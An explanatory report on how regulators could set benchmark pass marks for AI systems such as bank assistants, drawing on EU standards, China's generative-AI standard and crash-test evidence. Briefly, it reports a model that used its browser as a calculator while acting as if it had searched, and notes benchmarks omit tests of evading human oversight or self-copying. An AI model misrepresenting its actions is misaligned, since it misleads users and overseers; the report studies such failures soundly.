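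Even when finished, the standards may not contain a pass mark. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy draft as "not specific to any particular sector". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the standards to explain how to choose, measure and document accuracy, but to let providers and, in the end, the authorities decide what level is acceptable.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. In late November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. *Lost in Vagueness* adds that copyright restricts access even to finished standards. If a standard did include a pass mark, people turned down for a loan might be unable to read the rule that the lender's system had met.

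### Absolute marks, relative marks and limits on decline

An absolute mark is a fixed score, such as 90%. A relative mark depends on the tested group's results, for example no more than five points below the average. A limit on decline compares a system with its own earlier score. In the invented example below, the sector average is 93%. Except where noted, the three methods do not all give a bank the same verdict.

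| Bank | Last round | This round | Absolute: at least 90% | Relative: at least 88% | Decline: at most five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 91% | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| B | 84% | 89% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| C | 82% | 80% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| D (same verdict from all three) | 95% | 94% | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A relative pass mark is easy to set, but it depends on how the whole sector performs. If every bank's assistant gets worse, a poor one can still pass. If the rule fails the lowest tenth, three of 30 banks will fail each round even when all 30 are excellent. Relative marks are therefore a poor way to decide which banks have broken the law.

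A limit on decline catches problems that the other marks miss. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes an advice chatbot whose rate of made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1% in six weeks, after the firm rebuilt its document collection three times without changing the model. Under the AI Act, a system needs a new official assessment only after a "substantial modification", and it is unclear whether new documents would count as one. But Bank C would pass if the only requirement were a limit on decline, because its assistant was poor to begin with.

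An obvious way to start setting an absolute mark is to compare the system with people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use skin cancer detection to show that the right comparison depends on the job. Software that replaces a dermatologist's yearly check should do better than dermatologists, while software that helps a family doctor decide whom to refer might be useful with a lower score. Someone also has to decide whether to compare the software with the average dermatologist or the best one.

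For a new task with no record of human performance, the regulator has to set the maximum error rate from the harm it will accept. Suppose a bank's assistant makes 10,000 payments a day and the regulator will accept two a day going to the wrong person, an error rate of 0.02%. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 15,000 test payments with no errors to support a claim that the assistant meets that limit. This is feasible with dummy accounts, because a program can check the ledger, but a test of 500 tasks would be too small to support the claim.

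A single accuracy score can also be worthless when the important cases are rare. One skin cancer app was advertised as 99.8% accurate, but melanoma is so rare that a program always answering "no cancer" could score about as well across the whole population. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, an assistant that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. The regulator therefore needs separate scores for missed frauds and false alarms.

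### A formula for the mark

Paul and Nandy combine a limit on decline with an absolute minimum:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerated loss)

The threshold is either the floor or the baseline minus the tolerated loss, whichever is higher. The floor comes from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once there is one. The baseline is the score the provider claimed in its technical documents, and the tolerated loss is the largest drop the provider has declared acceptable.

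Suppose the floor is 80%, the baseline is 92% and the tolerated loss is five points. The baseline minus the loss is 87%, which is above the floor, so the threshold is 87%. An assistant that now scores 86% fails, even though its score is above the floor. If the baseline were 83%, subtracting five points would give 78%, so the 80% floor would apply instead.

The formula's main advantage is that the provider has to record all three numbers and their sources, so an assessor can dispute any of them. Its weakness is that the provider supplies two of them. A bank that honestly claims 96% has to stay above 91%, while a bank that claims 85% for an equally good assistant only has to stay above 80%. A regulator could fix this by taking the baseline from its own previous test round and setting the same tolerated loss for everyone.

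Paul and Nandy tried their full set of automated checks, including this formula, on two systems in use. For the advice chatbot, the checks found the same eight problems as a manual audit by experts and took 18 hours of work instead of 72. This is good evidence that the checks save labour, though it comes from only two systems. It is not evidence that any particular floor is right, and Paul and Nandy accept that their thresholds still rest on expert judgement.

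### How often a mark gives the wrong verdict

Because scores are uncertain, some banks will wrongly pass or fail wherever the pass mark is set. Suppose the mark is 90% and the test has 500 tasks. By the standard-error formula, an assistant with a true success rate of 88% will pass about 8% of the time, and one with a true rate of 92% will fail about 5% of the time. With 2,000 tasks, the chance of wrongly passing the first assistant falls to about 0.3%, and the chance of wrongly failing the second falls to less than 0.1%.

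Retakes make undeserved passes more common. If the bank at 88% can try three times, with new tasks each time, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 23%. The regulator should therefore pool the results of all the attempts instead of counting the best one.

Using several pass marks causes the opposite problem. Suppose a bank's assistant has to meet separate marks for fees, payments, complaints and fraud alarms, and a good assistant has a 5% chance of failing each by bad luck. If the four results are independent, a good assistant has about a 19% chance of failing at least one.

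The regulator also has to decide whether borderline scores should count for or against the bank. If it wants strong evidence that the true rate is at least 90%, it can require a score of about 92.2%, or 461 of the 500 tasks. An assistant whose true rate is exactly 90% would then pass only about 5% of the time, instead of about half. But an assistant with a true rate of 92% would fail more than half the time. That may be acceptable for payments, where mistakes cost customers money, but it seems too strict for questions about branch opening hours. For banks close to the threshold, the simplest solution is to run more tasks before deciding.

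### China's numerical marks

China has written down the kind of numbers the EU has avoided. Its national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. The standard was developed from TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024. The figures below come from TC260-003.

A provider must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, ranging from politically forbidden content to discrimination and breaches of privacy. It must test its service on at least 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The last limit is sensible because without it a service could meet the other thresholds by refusing almost everything.

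The "T" in the standard's number means that it is recommended, not compulsory. Its force comes from a separate rule that, since 2023, has required providers of public generative AI services that could influence public opinion to assess their security and file with the authorities. The technical document supplied the checks for that assessment. In this way, a standard can become very hard to avoid while remaining voluntary.

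The Chinese marks would make a poor sector benchmark. Each provider assembles its own questions, so scores from different companies are not comparable. The main mark also concerns whether content is acceptable, much of it on political grounds, so a bank's assistant could meet it while quoting the wrong overdraft fee. The sample size is better than in the example above, since with 1,000 questions a service with a true rate of 88% would pass a 90% mark only about 3% of the time.

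### One mark for everyone, or one for each use

*Lost in Vagueness* argues that standards for robustness have to depend on the context. It compares two systems that detect disease in medical images. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer, with images they had altered to fool it. Others trained a tuberculosis detector on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Although the tasks are similar, a score on either test would be of little use for judging the other system. The study therefore proposes general standards for terms and principles, with detailed standards for each field under them. The standards bodies would also keep a repository of benchmarks and testing methods, to which providers could propose additions.

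Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work across all high-risk uses. The reply is that authorities cannot enforce a standard that leaves everything to context. Suppose an authority thinks 84% accuracy is too low for a lender's assistant. The lender can answer that it chose a measure, justified it and documented the result, as the law requires. Without a reference level, the authority has to prove from scratch that 84% is inappropriate for this use, and it may well lose.

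This reply is a strong argument against vague standards, but not against the detailed standards for each use that *Lost in Vagueness* recommends. The paper also warns that vague standards allow arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. The disagreement is about how many systems one number can cover. A number is easiest to defend when the systems do nearly the same job and their mistakes are about equally serious. "Routine payments by customer assistants" is probably a narrow enough category, while "AI in finance" is too broad.

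Detailed standards cost more because each group needs its own tasks and reviewers. The Joint Research Centre has also asked for a few general standards, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. A benchmark for bank assistants is therefore more likely to come from financial supervisors than from the committee writing the AI Act's standards.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes limiting the cost of testing general-purpose models by testing them in tiers. Every model would take a fairly cheap test of its general abilities and of warning signs such as manipulation. Only models that crossed a threshold, showed a warning sign or were meant for sensitive uses would go on to expensive safety tests.

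The same idea would suit banks. Suppose 12 of 30 banks have assistants that can pay anyone, and the other 18 have assistants that can pay only familiar recipients. If a full test takes three weeks and a light one takes three working days, testing the first group fully and the second lightly would take about 47 team-weeks, instead of 90 for testing all 30 fully. The danger is that a bank whose assistant wrongly seemed low-risk would avoid the full test. The regulator could guard against this by fully testing a few of the 18, chosen at random.

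### Using test results to revise the rule

The first version of any pass mark will probably be wrong somewhere, so the rule needs a way to change. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance*, describe how evidence could move through the AI Act's institutions. Companies produce it when they test their systems for their own assessment, for an outside assessor, or in a regulatory sandbox, where firms try out products under a regulator's supervision. National authorities and the AI Office combine the evidence, and the Commission can then use it to change the detailed rules. The standards bodies can also revise their standards.

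A single firm's result is too weak to justify changing a law, and results from different methods can't be combined. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues therefore want sandboxes to include a shared technical environment for testing systems in a consistent, repeatable way. The AI Act already requires sandboxes to support tools for testing and benchmarking. Each member state should have at least one sandbox running by August 2027, and the Digital Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up another for the systems it supervises.

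The proposal is a theoretical model, so it does not show that sandboxes have improved any rule. One obstacle, according to the proposal, is that companies fear a sandbox will not protect them from penalties under other laws, such as medical device law. If the firms with the worst problems stay away, a benchmark based on the pooled results may be too hard for the rest of the market to meet.

If every bank's assistant scores above 98% in a round of testing, the regulator could raise the pass mark or test less often. But if banks with high scores refund as many misdirected payments as banks with low scores, the test is probably measuring the wrong thing, and raising the pass mark would not help.

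Vanschoren recommends updating benchmarks and thresholds every six months, on the advice of an expert group. A legislature cannot amend a law that quickly, so it could put the duty to meet the threshold in the law and leave the tasks and the threshold itself to a technical annex that the regulator can change after consulting the banks. Banks would still need time to adapt, since an assistant that met the old threshold might need a new model or lower payment limits to meet the new one. The regulator could report each bank's result against the new threshold for one round of testing before it takes effect.

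## What a pass mark cannot show

Suppose a bank's assistant scores 94% on a regulator's test with a pass mark of 90%. Critics of benchmarks as regulatory standards think this does not show that the assistant is fit for the bank's customers, even if the tasks stayed secret, the regulator allowed for chance when it set the mark, nobody tuned the system to the test and the score is accurate.

### From the test to the bank's customers

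*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares AI tests with crash tests. If a car protects its driver in a crash at 100 km/h, engineers expect it to do so at any lower speed, because they know how speed and construction affect the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of deep learning, the method behind language models. A model learns billions of statistical patterns and may give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, so testers cannot predict which changes to a question will change the answer.

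Researchers put 160 dangerous requests from a published safety test to 11 models. They gave each model 20 versions of every request, changing only the wording and layout of the instructions around it. Another model judged whether each of the 35,200 answers was a proper refusal. The scores for the best and worst versions differed by at least five points for most models, and by as much as 20 for Mixtral 8x7B. A model whose scores ranged from 87% to 92% would pass or fail a 90% mark depending on which version the testers used.

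However, the gap between the best and worst of 20 scores exaggerates the usual variation. For the typical model, only about a quarter of the pairs of versions compared gave significantly different results. The models were also small by current standards. But the basic claim has wide support. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict how AI behaves in the real world.

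The comparison also makes crash tests look more dependable than they are. Engineers can use physics to infer how a car will do at lower speeds, but buyers could not infer how it would do if the other front corner hit the barrier. The evidence that crash ratings matter on the road comes largely from records of real crashes. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared driver deaths in frontal crashes with the results of the institute's front-corner test, allowing for the driver's age and sex and the car's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated "good" were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated "poor". Drivers of cars rated "marginal" were 5% less likely to die than drivers of "poor" cars, a difference that could be due to chance.

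IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) linked a good rating on an earlier test to a much larger difference, a 70% lower risk of death in left-side crashes. The 12% figure is probably too low for the crashes that the front-corner test imitates, because the federal data do not separate them from other frontal crashes.

A regulator could check its benchmark for bank assistants against refund records in the same way, and much faster. Suppose two banks each make 10,000 payments a day. One sends 0.1% of them, or 10 a day, to the wrong person, and the other sends 12% fewer, or 8.8 a day. About 50 days of records would be enough to tell the two banks apart. The comparison would be fair only if their customers make similar payments and report mistakes equally often.

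Some developers have begun to forecast how a model will behave in use before releasing it. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI took real conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. The team counted misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real conversations. Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time on the same kinds of misbehaviour.

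For the newest model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. In one kind of misbehaviour, the model used its web browser as a calculator but acted as if it had searched for the answer. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues also accept that a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own models. Even so, a published forecast has an advantage over a pass, because outsiders can later check whether it was right.

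A regulator could also ask for a limited statistical guarantee. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that an authority first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. Testers then make random changes to inputs within that range and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. Gadi Perl also co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, so the two positions seem compatible. A score reveals little about inputs in general but can support a claim about a stated range of them.

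Proving that failures are very rare is difficult. By the 3/*n* rule, a claim of at most one failure in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Levy and Perl's method needs far fewer because it extrapolates from the model's confidence scores, assuming that they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. When researchers put random typing errors into text for language models, the scores often did not fit that distribution. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures in the cases that researchers could check exhaustively. That is accurate enough to support a claim of 94%, but not a claim of one failure in a million. The guarantee also excludes deliberate attacks, so it could cover a bank's badly scanned invoices but not its doctored ones.

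*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three conditions for inferring a system's behaviour in use from a test. The sample must be big enough, the test inputs must resemble real ones, and success must carry over to inputs outside the test. A regulator can pay for a bigger sample and draw its tasks from real requests. Showing that success carries over is harder, and new tasks in each round help only with the kinds of request testers have thought of.

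Stanovsky and colleagues would rather not rely on benchmarks at all. For high-risk uses they want mandatory human oversight and audits of what systems do in practice. Human oversight of a bank's 10,000 daily payments would take about 11 people, at 30 seconds a payment. But if ten payments a day were misdirected, each person would check some 900 to find roughly one mistake, and most people would soon stop looking closely. Audits of live payments are more promising, though they find a mistake only after it has harmed a customer.

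### Requirements that no question tests

A test can predict well and still leave out most of what the law requires. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in *Bench-2-CoP*. They reviewed the benchmarks that five large developers report publicly, chose five widely used ones, and added a newer test of expert knowledge, for a total of 194,955 questions. They then took from the code 13 abilities and nine tendencies that developers should consider, and used a language model to identify which of these each question tests. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's decisions agreed well with those of human experts.

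On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions in each benchmark concerned made-up answers and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Some questions counted towards both. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. Five questions tested whether a model can act on its own.

The researchers also grouped the abilities and tendencies under the four large risks that the code names. A question can count towards more than one risk.

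| Risk | Questions that bear on it | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber attack | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of human control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even these figures are too high. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 concern whether a model agrees with human values, and most of those come from philosophy exams about ethical theories. The 88% for manipulation is high mainly because the researchers counted ordinary factual questions as tests of whether a model makes things up.

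The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests and a biological security test that two of the five developers report, and they did not examine the confidential tests that specialist companies run for developers. Their finding therefore covers only the well-known public benchmarks and does not show that nobody tests for these dangers. The code also applies to developers of general-purpose models, so the figures do not show how well a test would cover Article 15's requirements for a lender's assistant.

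Gaps of this kind are easier to fix than poor prediction. A regulator writes its own tasks, so it could publish a similar count of how many tasks test each requirement. If 300 of 500 tasks were about fees and only four about a dead customer's account, anyone could see the weakness before the round began. Some requirements would still need other evidence, such as a check that staff can stop a payment. Prandi and colleagues recommend a "portfolio of evidence" that includes attack tests and monitoring.

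However, a count like this finds gaps only in an existing list. Using a browser as a calculator, as OpenAI's model did, would probably not have been on any list. The company's method would have caught that behaviour before release, because the method searched realistic conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour as well as counting known ones.

### Tests that measure something else

A task may also fail to measure the ability it is named for. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a Joint Research Centre review of roughly a hundred publications, groups the faults of benchmarks under nine headings. Its views are the researchers' own and not the European Commission's official position. One of its examples is a model that appeared to be good at spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition.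 When researchers removed the images with drains, the model's performance fell by more than 20%.

A bank's AI assistant could score 100% on a test of whether it passes complaints to staff just by looking for the word "complaint", if that word appeared in every complaint in the test and in no other message. It would then miss the customer who writes "I've been waiting three weeks for my money".

Some tests also fail to measure what testers say they measure. Exam questions are a poor measure of legal skill because lawyers' daily work is different. Scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general ability, so a developer can present a more capable model as a safer one. A regulator could check for this by comparing banks' security scores with their functioning scores. If both scores rank the banks in almost the same order, the security test may add little information.

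Basic documentation is often missing too. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 well-known language-model benchmarks, only four of which came with the code needed to repeat the results. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a review of 445 benchmarks, which found that more than half had either a disputed definition of what they measured or no definition.

Most of these benchmarks come from researchers who wanted to compare models or methods, and many claim to measure something as broad as reasoning or fairness. The criticism matters less for payments, which a regulator can check in the ledger, than for complaints and explanations, where people can disagree about what a good answer is. Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks cannot yet be the only or main source of the assurance that policymakers want. But they point out that cars, aircraft and medicines must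 meet strict safety rules, and they see no reason why AI could not have similar assurances. They call for standard ways to judge which benchmarks deserve trust.

### Who decides what counts

Every benchmark reflects decisions about what matters. Suppose one bank's assistant gets 97% of fee questions and 79% of complaints right, and another's gets 93% and 91%. If fee questions make up nine-tenths of the score, the first assistant scores higher, 95.2% to 92.8%. If the two count equally, the second scores higher, 92% to 88%. The right weighting depends on how much worse it is to mishandle a complaint than to misquote a fee, which statistics cannot settle.

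Branford and Kraft argue that a small group of people makes such decisions for everyone else. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five forms of oppression, and find four of them in AI benchmarking: exploitation, marginalisation, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. Well-funded laboratories and elite universities write the most influential tests. Other researchers must compete on those terms to gain recognition, and the public must accept the scores because it cannot check them. Many popular tests over-represent Western places and male subjects, so developers have little reason to collect data about other places or people.

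The cited examples of misuse involve companies. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI to create a difficult mathematics benchmark and later advertised its o3 model's results on it. The two had agreed to keep the arrangement secret until the model's launch.

Branford and Kraft write mainly about AI research, where nobody has to answer to the public for the choice of test. A regulator usually has to consult and give reasons. If it did not test, each bank would still decide privately how much a lost complaint matters. Levy and Perl make a similar point about speed limits, which reflect how many deaths a society will accept in return for faster travel. They think an authority should publicly state its acceptable failure rate before anyone runs a test.

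But people can be consulted without having any real influence, which Branford and Kraft call powerlessness. A consumer group might attend every meeting and never get a task changed. Branford and Kraft want regulators to require recurring evaluations for each local context and use, with places where the people affected can challenge decisions. Recurring tests of bank assistants would meet part of this demand, but a single set of tasks for the whole sector would not reflect local contexts. Adapting the test to each bank's customers, though, makes the banks harder to compare. One compromise would be a common core of tasks plus a section that customer groups help to write, scored separately.

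### When every firm passes the same test

Published crash tests have changed how companies build cars. When IIHS introduced its driver-side front-corner test in 2012, only about 10% of the vehicles it tested earned a "good" rating and 40% were rated "poor", according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). By 2016, 13 manufacturers had altered the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a "good" rating. By 2023, almost every vehicle did.

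IIHS (2026) estimates that improvements prompted by five of its tests saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. Its researchers compared death rates for cars with different ratings, then calculated how many more people would have died if the share of good ratings had not risen. The institute was assessing its own programme, and the researchers attributed the whole rise to the tests, although carmakers would presumably have made some improvements anyway. Even half as many lives saved would be a very large benefit.

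The same test left many cars with weaker protection on the passenger side, as IIHS found when it ran passenger-side crashes in 2016. Of the seven small SUVs it crashed, one was rated "good", three "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor". In the one rated "poor", a Toyota RAV4, the passenger's space caved in by up to 13 inches more than the driver's had, and the door opened. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identifies greater intrusion into the passenger's space as the main reason for the lower ratings.

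The ratings alone slightly overstate the problem. Three of the seven cars, including two of those rated "acceptable", had similar structures on both sides, while the other four were clearly weaker on the passenger's side. The results show that many of the improvements did not reach passengers, but not that the test made passengers less safe than before. IIHS had encouraged carmakers to strengthen the driver's side first, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger.

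The institute also ran an older frontal test on the passenger's side of two of the cars, and both did well. Carmakers sell many models around the world, and countries that drive on the left run that test on the other side. Testers in those countries had unintentionally protected passengers elsewhere by giving carmakers a reason to build both sides alike. Only IIHS ran the front-corner test, so carmakers had no such reason there.

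Shared blind spots matter more in a sector where firms depend on one another. Suppose 30 banks each use an AI assistant with a 5% chance of falling for a new kind of fraud. On average, 1.5 banks will be vulnerable. If the assistants differ enough for their weaknesses to be independent, the chance that ten or more banks are vulnerable at once is about one in a million. If the banks have all copied the design that did best in the last test, the average is still 1.5, but there is a 5% chance that all 30 are vulnerable and one fraud could hit them all in the same week.

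Public AI benchmarks already show this kind of concentration. In Prandi and colleagues' collection, a single benchmark supplies 96.4% of the questions about discriminatory bias. It covers nine protected characteristics from a largely Western point of view, so a developer whose model does well on it could still know little about bias in other settings.

Banks that rent the same few models would share weaknesses even without an official test, and a regulator that tests all their assistants can measure how much they share. If two assistants each fail 30 of 500 tasks and their failures are unrelated, they should have about two failures in common (30 × 30/500 = 1.8). If they have 20 in common, they probably have the same weakness, or those 20 tasks are hard for every assistant. Comparing them with assistants built on other models would help to show which explanation is right. The regulator could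 publish this overlap along with the scores. The unfamiliar conditions that guard against tuning would also reduce the benefit of copying last year's best design.

### What practitioners trust

Many of the people who would have to rely on such scores already prefer other evidence. In an anonymous poll about AI agents at an April 2026 workshop, which the Alan Turing Institute organised with the FCA, participants considered stress tests and attack tests more informative about behaviour in use than benchmarks or sandboxes, Goel reports. The workshop had more than 30 participants from large financial institutions, and most of the audience was directly involved in deploying or governing AI. The poll did not include live testing as an option, so it does not show that they would prefer a stress test to evidence from real customers.

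The poll measured opinion, and OpenAI's results partly contradict it. Prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were bad at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more common. The two findings could both be true if stress tests reveal what can go wrong but are poor at estimating how often it will. A bank needs to know how often as well as what, since it might accept an occasional wrong fee but not a payment limit that a fraudster can get round.

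Participants most wanted benchmarks for rare, serious failures and for whether a system follows policy, stays within its limits and passes cases to staff when it should. A regulator could write tasks for these. But participants also thought the most underestimated risk was failures that appear only when systems are live and connected to one another, which no test of one bank's assistant in isolation would find.

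Panellists also thought that building tests quickly was more important than benchmarking, because business teams may bypass the staff who check models for risk if testing is slow. If a regulator's annual round of tests held up every new version, banks would have a similar reason to bypass the regulator.

### Uses that survive

The objections apply most strongly to treating a pass as approval. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) is sharply critical of current tests of AI agents but accepts that they still give a "directional signal". That signal is enough for several purposes.

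A benchmark works well for screening, because a regulator learns more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assistants are unsafe, and a test fails 80 of them along with 45 of the 900 safe ones. Of the 125 that fail, 64% are unsafe, so each deserves a closer look. Of the 875 that pass, 20 are unsafe, so a pass lowers the risk from 10% to about 2%. But those 20 may have the faults the test is worst at finding.

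Scores can also be compared if the test conditions match real use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, and that the format can reverse the ranking of models. Customers send assistants ordinary messages, not multiple-choice questions, so a regulator should test with ordinary messages, in several wordings, and publish the range of scores.

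A test can be less accurate and still detect decline, because the regulator compares an assistant with its own earlier results and many of the test's faults affect both rounds. If the assistant handled 91% of complaints correctly in March and 80% of comparable ones in September, something has probably changed, even if the test measures complaint handling imperfectly. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, partly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions and settings during that time. Light tests at regular intervals would therefore catch some declines that testing only at each new release would miss.

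Finally, a score can help a regulator decide where to send its inspectors. If a bank's score was low or falling, inspectors would read the logs, pose as customers and compare the results with refunds, and the regulator would act on their findings instead of the score. A false alarm would then take up some of the bank's staff time, but the bank could keep using the assistant. If the regulator could inspect eight of 30 banks a year, it might choose five by their scores and three at random, so that no bank could rely on a good score to avoid inspection. If the random inspections kept finding as many serious faults as the others, the regulator would know that its test needed rewriting.
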